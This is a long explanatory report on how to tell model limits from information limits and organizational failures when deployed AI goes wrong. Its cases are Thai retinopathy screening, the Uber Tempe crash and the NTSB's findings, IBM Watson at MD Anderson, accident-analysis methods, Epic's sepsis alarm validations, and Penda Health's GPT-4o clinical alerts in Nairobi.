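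The two studies cannot serve as a before-and-after comparison of an upgrade, even though the accuracy results came out two years after the fieldwork. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues screened their patients between December 2018 and March 2020, before the fieldwork appeared in print. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team did its fieldwork alongside a study of the system's performance. The software could grade well and still reject many images in the same period.

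To find the cause of the rejections, an analyst would give the rejected images to specialists. If the specialists could read them, a better model probably could have too, and the cause would be a model limit. If they could not, the images lacked the necessary information. This information limit might come from the lighting, the camera or the nurse's training, or from the patient, since cataracts and small pupils can spoil a photograph even in a well-run clinic.

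Google's researchers did something similar for a different purpose. Beede and colleagues describe a change to the study's rules that had eye specialists review the rejected images and the patients' medical records before anyone decided on a referral. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip without any change to the software, so part of the harm came from the original referral rule. But the specialists also had the records, so a correct decision would not prove that the image was readable. The nurses believed that some rejected scans showed no disease. They may have been right, although the researchers also found that nurses varied in their ability to assess such images.

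American experience suggests that clinics can prevent some rejections. The director of the retina service at the University of Illinois Chicago, commenting in MDedge on a program at Temple University, calls unreadable images a "fixable" problem if clinics train their photographers and keep monitoring them. A Thai nurse with dozens of patients an hour may not be able to take that much care.

A ceiling calculation estimates roughly how much perfecting each step would help. Suppose one in five patients with sight-threatening disease has an unreadable photograph, and the software detects 91.4% of the others. Then 73% of these patients get a correct result on the day. Perfect photographs would raise that to 91%, and perfect grading of the readable photographs would raise it to 80%. The true figures may differ, because a fifth of images is not necessarily a fifth of patients, but unreadable photographs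 seem to cause more missed cases than grading errors do. A model that tolerates poorer photographs could recover some of the same patients as better lighting, so knowing which step fails does not settle who should fix it.

Yuan and Lee also question how typical the study's conditions were, because its second readers were retina specialists and the graders in Thailand's ordinary screening program are not. In terms of the four-cell table, the study measured the software in a better organization than most patients would encounter. Yuan and Lee add that the study did not prove the expected benefits, such as more patients following up on a referral, and that specialist treatment might be unavailable even to patients who sought it.

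Google continued the program and announced in October 2024 that it was licensing the model to partners in India and Thailand. It said the model had supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. The partners still had to seek local regulatory approval, according to MobiHealthNews' *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand*. In February 2025, Google set a goal of about a million free screenings in Thailand over ten years through Perceptra, a Thai medical AI firm (*Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings*, 2025). According to that announcement, 6 million people in Thailand have diabetes. At the time of the fieldwork, the health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, which would now be 3.6 million people. Google's goal averages about 100,000 screenings a year, or about 3% of that number.

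Perceptra has experience getting AI into Thai hospitals. A promotional article from the Thai news outlet Bangkokbiznews (2026) reports that 611 hospitals use its chest X-ray software and that the firm worked through workflow problems hospital by hospital. According to a press release on the Thai news site Sanook (2026), the ministry signed an agreement with the drug company Bayer in November 2026 that includes AI eye screening and is meant to raise the number of people screened from 2 million to 4 million.

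These plans show continued demand, but not how often the eye software now rejects an image or how many patients reach treatment. Thailand's Department of Medical Services has registered a study, *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*, that compares AI screening with screening by health staff. If the study is done under ordinary conditions, it could provide the comparison missing from the earlier research.

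### How much better is "better"?

All of these tests depend on what the analyst means by a better organization or a better model. A clinic where a retina specialist checked every photograph would get good results with almost any software, but it wouldn't need the software. An analyst who used that clinic as the standard for a better organization would almost never find the model at fault.

The choice of standard can also shift all the blame to the model. If the standard is a model that reads blurred photographs, runs without an internet connection, telephones patients and arranges their transport, no failure counts as the organization's, because the model has taken over the organization's work.

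Less extreme choices also change the result. In the invented example, the better organization tripled the success rate. Suppose the analyst instead considers a more modest reform, which raises success from 20% to 30% with the actual model and from 30% to 45% with the better one. The joint gain is now 25 points, and the Shapley value is 12.5 points each for the model and the organization. The model's share has risen from 29% to 50%, although both models are the same as before.

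Analysts can limit this freedom by defining "better" before they know the results and by choosing alternatives that were available at the time, at a stated cost. A better clinic might be one that performs as well as the best quarter of clinics with similar funding, and a better model might be the best one then on sale. By that standard, it was fair to expect the Thai clinics to have better lighting and a training course, but not a specialist each, because the country had only 200 specialists.

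Whether a failure counts as technical or organizational can change over time. If no product on sale can read dim photographs, a clinic is not at fault for lacking one. Once the clinic can afford a product that reads them, rejecting a dim photograph is partly a procurement failure.

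## How accident investigations assign causes

Nobody can repeat a fatal accident with a different model or a better-run organization, so investigators have to reconstruct events and judge which of many conditions mattered. Their conclusions depend on the evidence, but also on their method, what the inquiry was set up to examine, and where they stop asking questions.

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was on a test drive, and the operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

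### What the software did

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. That left enough time to stop, since full braking would have taken 2.1 seconds. But the software kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
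| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer around it; a one-second delay on braking begins |
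| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out which way she was moving. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had also not included jaywalking among the things a pedestrian might intend to do.

Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not just make it less severe, and by then it was too late to prevent one.

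The delay probably mattered less than it seems to, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, under that limit, a car that started braking at once would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. The earlier period of more than four seconds, in which the software had detected her but not predicted her path, mattered more.

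This was a model limit, because better software could have avoided the error with the same inputs. Uber later simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, which recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But Uber stood to benefit from that result and had changed the software after studying this crash, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the new version would handle other unusual situations.

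### What the company had disabled and what the operator did

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had it switch off whenever the self-driving system was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had a commercial interest in the result, and its simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research in Britain tested a real car with a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

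The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving and looked up only about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

Uber banned phone use and filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, after a new tablet made it easier to take notes on the car's behavior.

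Better software, the factory braking or an attentive operator would each probably have prevented the death. Substitution tests therefore cannot rank the three.

### How the NTSB ranked the causes

The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency (people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails). It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The last factors it listed were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

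The NTSB left the software's error out of this ranking. It included the error in its detailed findings, but as a risk that Uber "did not adequately manage". The NTSB reasoned that anyone testing an unfinished system should expect it to fail, so the danger depends on the safeguards around it. This approach is reasonable for a test program, but it treats a technical limit as an organizational failing. It would be harder to apply to a finished car sold to the public.

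The ranking is also a poor guide to what the NTSB wanted changed. The NTSB ranked the operator first among the causes but addressed all six recommendations to organizations: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber.

### Three methods applied to the same crash

Root cause analysis often means asking "why?" repeatedly, a technique Toyota popularized. The investigator states what happened, finds a cause that the evidence supports, asks why that cause was present, and continues until reaching something that can be corrected. The NTSB's findings provide plausible answers for at least two such chains of questions.

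| | Starting from the operator | Starting from the software |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the car hit her? | The operator did not brake | The software did not brake |
| Why not? | She was looking at her phone | It predicted the collision too late |
| Why? | Supervisors rarely checked the recordings | It discarded her earlier positions |
| Why did nobody correct this? | Uber had no manager solely responsible for the risks of road testing | Uber had no manager solely responsible for the risks of road testing |
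| Why was that possible? | Arizona did not require a safety plan | Arizona did not require a safety plan |

An investigator of the Uber crash who stops at the immediate causes will blame the operator for using a phone or the model for predicting too late. Tracing either cause further back leads to Uber's management, and then to the state. Investigations that go back this far tend to end at organizations, because somebody chose, approved or tolerated every machine, while shorter ones tend to end at the last person who could have acted. The NTSB told the US Senate that most road deaths "can be directly linked to human error", but those deaths may also have many earlier causes.

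The British psychologist James Reason compared an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. An investigator using his model lists the defenses that should have stopped the accident and works out how each one failed. The investigator then connects active failures, which are errors by people directly involved, to latent conditions, which are weaknesses that may have existed for years. At Tempe, Uber had switched off the factory braking, restricted its own system's braking, removed the second operator and seldom used the recordings, so almost everything depended on one person's attention.

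Reason's accident model is biased toward organizational causes because organizations provide most defenses. Investigators who use it tend to leave out an AI model's error because that error is the hazard the defenses were meant to catch. The NTSB treated Uber's software in a similar way. Hindsight is another problem, because after any accident an investigator can think of one more defense that would have prevented it.

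Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed CAST (Causal Analysis using Systems Theory) partly to reduce hindsight bias. The investigator defines the harm that the system should have prevented, then draws a diagram of everything that controlled the system, from software to regulators, and the instructions and feedback that passed between them. For each controller, the investigator asks what it was responsible for, what information it had, and why its action made sense at the time. Finally, the investigator looks for faults in the connections between controllers and recommends changes.

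In Tempe, the operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving and had reason to expect another uneventful trip. The new tablet let one person do two jobs, so Uber's managers could put more cars on the road. The engineers wanted to keep the car from braking violently for false alarms. An investigator using CAST would point to the missing feedback among these people. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely saw the recordings, and the software didn't alert the operator when the one-second delay began.

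CAST tends to attribute accidents to the design of the whole system, both technical and organizational. This is fairer to individuals than a short series of "why" questions. But CAST is not designed to rank causes, so it is less useful to someone choosing between a better model and better supervision.

### How scope decides the answer: Watson at MD Anderson

In 2013, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston and IBM announced the Oncology Expert Advisor. According to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017), the system was meant to apply IBM's Watson software to the records of leukemia and lung cancer patients, so that clinicians could advise on care and match patients with clinical trials. The center put the project on hold in late 2016. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* gives the cost as more than $62.1 million.

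That figure comes from a University of Texas System audit whose title begins *Special Review of Procurement Procedures*. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) reports that MD Anderson had skirted the university system's procurement rules, and according to an article carried by MacSurfer, most of the agreements did not go through competitive bidding. The auditors expressly declined to judge the AI system's scientific basis or capabilities.

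The audit is good evidence of institutional friction, but it does not show that the friction caused the failure. A hospital can end up with useful software or software that doesn't work, whether or not it follows purchasing rules.

Later reporting suggested a technical cause. In 2018 the health news site STAT described internal IBM documents in which specialists criticized unsafe and incorrect treatment advice from Watson for Oncology and linked the problem to training on a small number of hypothetical cases. However, Watson for Oncology was a different product from the Houston system, and IBM had trained it with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The reporting gives reason to doubt the Houston system, but only testing that system on MD Anderson's own cases could confirm the doubt. Scope also matters when interpreting the Pentagon's inquiry into the strike on a school in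 Minab and the inquiry into a West Midlands Police report that contained invented facts.

### Methods designed for AI

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, has a taxonomy of failure causes that labels incidents by the system's goal, the technology it used and the technical failure behind the harm. Public reports often lack technical detail, so the labels sensibly distinguish known causes from potential ones. However, labels for technical failures cannot capture organizational causes, such as a supervisor never watching the recordings.

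*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) reviews the literature on how AI use leads to cybersecurity failures in government and includes only causes that were "institutionally attributable". Its ten causes include missing procurement policies and employees' use of unapproved AI tools. Even the opacity of AI models appears mainly as an obstacle to oversight. Raji and colleagues made the opposite choice and collected examples of faulty technology, so neither collection can show which kind of cause is more common.

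Failure mode and effects analysis is an older engineering method that people usually apply before anything goes wrong. Engineers list the ways each part could fail, the causes, the signs that would reveal a failure and the controls that would limit it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adapts the method to AI by separating four levels:

- **Component:** a model makes a wrong prediction, for example, or a data source breaks.
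- **Operational loop:** the system skips a check, trusts outdated memory or asks for help too late.
- **Conduct:** an AI agent does something it had no authority to do.
- **Network and governance:** errors spread between systems, or the oversight of them is weak.

A single incident can involve several levels. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component seems to have failed by itself. In Tempe, the changing classifications would count as a component failure, the silent one-second delay as a failure of the operational loop, and the lack of a safety manager as a governance failure.

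This suits mixed causes better than a single label, but the analyst still has to decide which level to emphasize. The paper treats the nonexistent references in a Deloitte report for the Australian government as primarily a component failure. An analyst could equally emphasize Deloitte's review process, since a person could have looked up the references. The paper also warns against calculating failure rates from incident collections, because they rarely record how much a system was used.

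### Do investigators agree with each other?

There is little evidence on whether two investigators with the same file would name the same causes. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods, including CAST and one based on Reason's model, to the Tempe crash. They concluded that there is "scant, if any" information about the reliability (whether different analysts get the same result) or validity (whether the method finds the underlying causes) of most of the methods.

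The researchers recommended AcciMap, which charts decisions and events at every level from equipment to government and connects them with arrows. Their chart of the crash has 39 decisions, actions and events. But two of the four sets of criteria came from the work of Jens Rasmussen, who created AcciMap, and the researchers relied on their own expertise to score how practical the methods were. They also acknowledge that AcciMap's lack of a built-in list of causes raises concerns about reliability.

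Stanton and colleagues differ from the NTSB on some facts. They wrote that Uber disabled the factory braking because false detections could make the ride erratic, while the NTSB gave radar interference and conflicting brake commands as the reasons. They described the road as unlit, while the NTSB found that the streetlights were bright enough for an attentive operator to see the woman. Even so, both favored having two people in the car and leaving the factory braking on. Stanton and colleagues wrote with less evidence, before the NTSB had finished, so comparing the two accounts does not test whether investigators agree. A proper test would give several investigators the same file, have them work separately, and compare the causes they name.

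### Incentives in assigning blame

The people involved in an accident often benefit if investigators find a particular cause. For example, a vendor would rather blame careless users, while its customer would rather blame a faulty product. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has some protection from these pressures because it does not assign fault, and the law bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

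The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame can fall on the human nearest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

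The Tempe case fits this description only partly. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But she did have control, since she could have braked, and she was breaking a rule she knew. Uber, however, had given her a task that the NTSB said humans are "very poor" at, and had removed the colleague who might have noticed the phone. MITRE's *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021) describes an experiment in which 42 people had to follow a robot to an emergency exit during a fire scenario. The robot passed obvious exits and got lost, but 37 people kept following it. A company that relies on a human supervisor as its last safeguard should expect the supervisor to fail sometimes.

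Blaming the machine can be just as convenient, because nobody can discipline or sue software. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

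## Sepsis alarms in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and Tasi, 2026) puts the number of American adult hospitalizations for sepsis at 1.7 million a year. It cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

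Delaying antibiotics is more dangerous for some patients than for others. HealthDay's *NEWS2 Scores Can ID Patients With Suspected Sepsis Needing Timely Treatment* describes a study of 71,593 patients. Among those in shock, each extra hour before antibiotics was associated with a rise of 1.5 percentage points in the death rate. There was no link among patients with low scores on a bedside warning scale. An alarm therefore helps most if it identifies the sickest patients before their doctors notice the danger.

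### How the Epic Sepsis Model works

More than half of American hospitals use electronic health records from Epic Systems, which built a sepsis alarm into its software. Epic developed the alarm's model on about 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*) that the model has 50 input variables, including laboratory results, vital signs, medication orders, other illnesses and earlier hospital visits.

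The model is a logistic regression, which weights these inputs and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alarm, and Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8.

Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the first independent study of the model, objected to how Epic had defined sepsis when training it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to detect sepsis that clinicians had already recognized.

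### The first independent test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The patients had 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalizations (7%).

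The researchers measured how well the model distinguished patients with sepsis from other patients by calculating its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

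Michigan had set the alarm threshold at six. At that setting the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. It flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It caught only 183 cases in which clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, meaning no later than three hours after the onset of sepsis.

The researchers warned that so many false alarms could lead to alarm fatigue, the tendency of staff to stop responding when most alarms turn out to be wrong. The counts imply about eight flagged patients for each one with sepsis, although Healthcare Innovation gives the number as 15. If clinicians had reassessed patients every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have made 109 assessments per case. These figures describe the workload but not how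 staff responded to it. The study excluded hospitalizations in which the alarm could have reached staff, as *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) points out, so ignored alarms cannot explain the poor results.

### What perfect staff could have achieved

The published figures are enough to calculate an upper bound. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients the model missed still received timely antibiotics. The following table uses that percentage to split the missed cases, and the split is approximate because the 60% is rounded.

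| | Treated in time | Treated late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alarm | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| Model raised no alarm | 1,025 | 684 | 1,709 |
| Total | 1,685 | 867 | 2,552 |

If staff had acted perfectly on every alarm, they could have treated at most 183 more patients in time, raising the share from 66% to 73%. About 680 patients would still have received antibiotics late. Staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients for each one who benefited.

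A faultless model would have flagged all 867 patients who were treated late. If staff had acted on more than about a fifth of those alarms, it would have helped more than 183 patients, the most that the existing model could have helped at its threshold. Unless staff were very unresponsive, a better model would have helped more patients at Michigan than better compliance with the existing one. Lowering the existing model's threshold would have raised its maximum, but it would also have produced even more false alarms.

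### Accuracy before doctors suspected sepsis

Doctors often start treating sepsis before a patient meets the formal criteria for it. Kamran and colleagues therefore tested the same model on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and measured how well it performed before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the sign of suspicion. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria.

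| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the hospitalizations, so an alarm that was right 5% of the time did no better than picking patients at random. The gap between 0.87 and 0.47 also shows how a vendor and a hospital can report very different accuracy for the same model.

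One reason for the drop is label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain clues to the answer that would not be available when the prediction is needed. An order for a blood culture shows that a doctor already suspects an infection, and the model used antibiotics as an input. This is a model limit, because developers could have chosen other inputs from the same records and trained the model to predict an earlier event.

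Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, and losing the clues in doctors' orders cannot explain that fall because the model never had them. Earlier in a hospital stay, the record contains fewer measurements and the patient may show fewer signs of illness, which points to an information limit. Epic's model lost 0.15 and the comparison model lost 0.09, so the sparser record may account for more than half of the drop in Epic's AUC, although the two models differ too much for an exact split.

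A weakness of this evidence for an information limit is that both models were logistic regressions. A more powerful model might have found patterns in the early records that they missed.

### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using a single weighted sum, and Epic trains it on data from each hospital's own patients. It predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of both infection and organ damage.

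*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version triggered the alarms while the old one calculated its scores silently. The hospitals changed nothing else in their workflow, so this was close to a substitution test, though it measured accuracy and not patients' survival.

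The new version did better at every site and every threshold. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With both versions set to catch 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26% for the new version and 7% to 14% for the old.

| New version | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
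| AUC before clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

At Michigan, the old model scored 0.47 on records from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and the new one scored 0.80. These early records apparently contained much more useful information than the old model or Kamran's comparison model had extracted, which makes the information limit look less strict.

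The two Michigan figures are not fully comparable because they come from different years and use different definitions of sepsis. The new version's alarms could also have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis and would make the alarm look right. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates were similar to those in earlier years.

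The excluded patients matter more. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the new version's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. If those patients count as missed, an alarm set to catch 60% of the remaining cases would catch 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. The system does lack information about these patients, but a hospital could reduce that limit by drawing and testing blood sooner.

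False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alarms for eight hours reduces the number of alarms but does not make them more accurate. Dutta and colleagues found moderate performance and a high rate of false positives, and their results varied considerably depending on the definition used.

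Even an accurate prediction of Sepsis-3 may come after clinicians would have started treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started them seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The new version's correct alarms came a median of 1.9 hours before patients met the definition at Emory and 10.3 hours before at Oregon Health & Science University. A model trained on an earlier target might be more useful even if its AUC were lower.

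### Was the model badly set up?

Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement to Jercich for *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, saying the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said Michigan's threshold was low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients but not for ordinary doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms.

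The threshold cannot explain the low AUC, because AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds. Michigan's threshold of six was also within Epic's recommended range, and raising it would have pushed sensitivity below 33%. TechTarget describes a study at five other hospitals in which thresholds of eight to ten gave the model better specificity than older scoring methods. But at those thresholds the model missed more true cases than the older methods, two of which also gave earlier warnings.

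Epic added that the model, if used in real time, would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That is the most the alarm could have achieved at that threshold, even if staff had responded perfectly.

The argument for local tuning is stronger. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the old version of the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. With the new version, the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alarms or far too few. But the old version's weights were fixed, so a hospital could change the alarm threshold and not how the model ranked patients, and poor ranking was the main problem at Michigan.

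Comparing the two versions does not show how much local training contributed, because all four health systems had trained the new version on their own patients. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that training, which each hospital has to repeat, rather than from a better design.

Epic's more basic defense was that its accuracy figures were right for its own definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers agreed that Epic's analysis was not wrong and said the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. But accuracy at recognizing patients whom doctors are already treating has little value to a hospital deciding whether to buy the alarm.

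### Alarms with better results

The old Epic model did well in one randomized trial. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) covered 598 patients in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a safety-net health system in Cleveland. Half received standard care. For the others, the record also displayed a flag when the model predicted sepsis, and the system notified an emergency department pharmacist.

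Patients received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival with the alarm and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alarm group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 for those without the alarm. Antibiotic use did not rise. In ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, Yasir Tarabichi said the pharmacists valued the system most because it made them feel more involved in decisions.

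This is good evidence that a hospital can get some benefit from a weak model. It does not show how much of the benefit came from the model, because the trial tested the flag and the pharmacist together. A simpler alarm with the same pharmacists might have done as well. The trial was also small and, according to Barey, ended early because the results were good. Trials that stop for that reason tend to overstate the benefit.

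Results elsewhere were less encouraging. The Hospitalist reports that at another emergency department, the Epic alarm often sounded after doctors had ordered antibiotics. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6% at two county emergency departments in Texas. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *Do Customized Electronic Health Records Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians* describes a customized alarm that may have been earlier and more accurate than Epic's but did not speed up antibiotic orders.

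Studies of two other systems have reported fewer deaths. One is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) followed about 590,000 patients at five hospitals and analyzed about 6,900 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was about three percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alarm within three hours than when nobody did.

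The same model monitored every patient in that comparison, so the difference reflects how staff responded. That conclusion is uncertain, because clinicians may confirm an alarm faster when the signs are clear or the ward is quiet, and either could itself improve a patient's chances. The study did not include hospitals that used a different model with the same procedures.

COMPOSER is a deep learning model from the University of California San Diego that predicts sepsis. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared patients with sepsis treated before and after two emergency departments introduced it, about 6,200 in all. The share who died in the hospital fell by about two percentage points, and the share who received the full set of recommended treatments rose by about five.

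The departments introduced the model together with a new alert for nurses, so the study measured their combined effect. Other changes in care over the same two years could have contributed, although the researchers adjusted for earlier trends. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that the accuracy reported for TREWS and COMPOSER has generally been better than for Epic's new version, so a better model is plausibly part of the explanation. To separate the model's effect from the rollout's, researchers would have to assign patients at random to Epic's alarm or COMPOSER, with the same nurses, training and response rules for both.

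### Verdict

The old Epic model failed at Michigan mainly because of a model limit. Confidence in this is high for two reasons. Even if staff had performed perfectly, they could have helped only about a fifth of the patients treated late, and a replacement model ranked patients better at all four health systems that tried it. An information limit also contributed, most clearly in the first hour, before blood results arrive. Its size is uncertain, but the replacement model's results suggest it is smaller than Kamran's figures implied.

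Institutional friction better explains why such a weak alarm spread to hundreds of hospitals. Health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients, and in August 2025 more than 100 organizations were still using the old version, nearly three years after Epic released its replacement. Alarm fatigue plausibly contributed too wherever the alarm was live, but the Michigan studies did not measure it. Any estimate of how many lives a better model would save without changes in how staff respond has low confidence, because MetroHealth sped up treatment with the old model by involving its pharmacists.

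## Medical language models with different users and different support

The comparison of Epic's two sepsis models changed the software but not the hospitals' workflow. In two studies of medical language models, one in Nairobi clinics and one online in Britain, the model stayed largely the same while its users or the support those users received changed. Both studies used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced with much stronger models.

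### Alerts for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship see most patients. In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool that commented on a patient's record when the officer clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. But officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

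Penda then rebuilt the tool to give officers advice without their having to ask. Each time an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. A green checkmark means no concern, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert pops up, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

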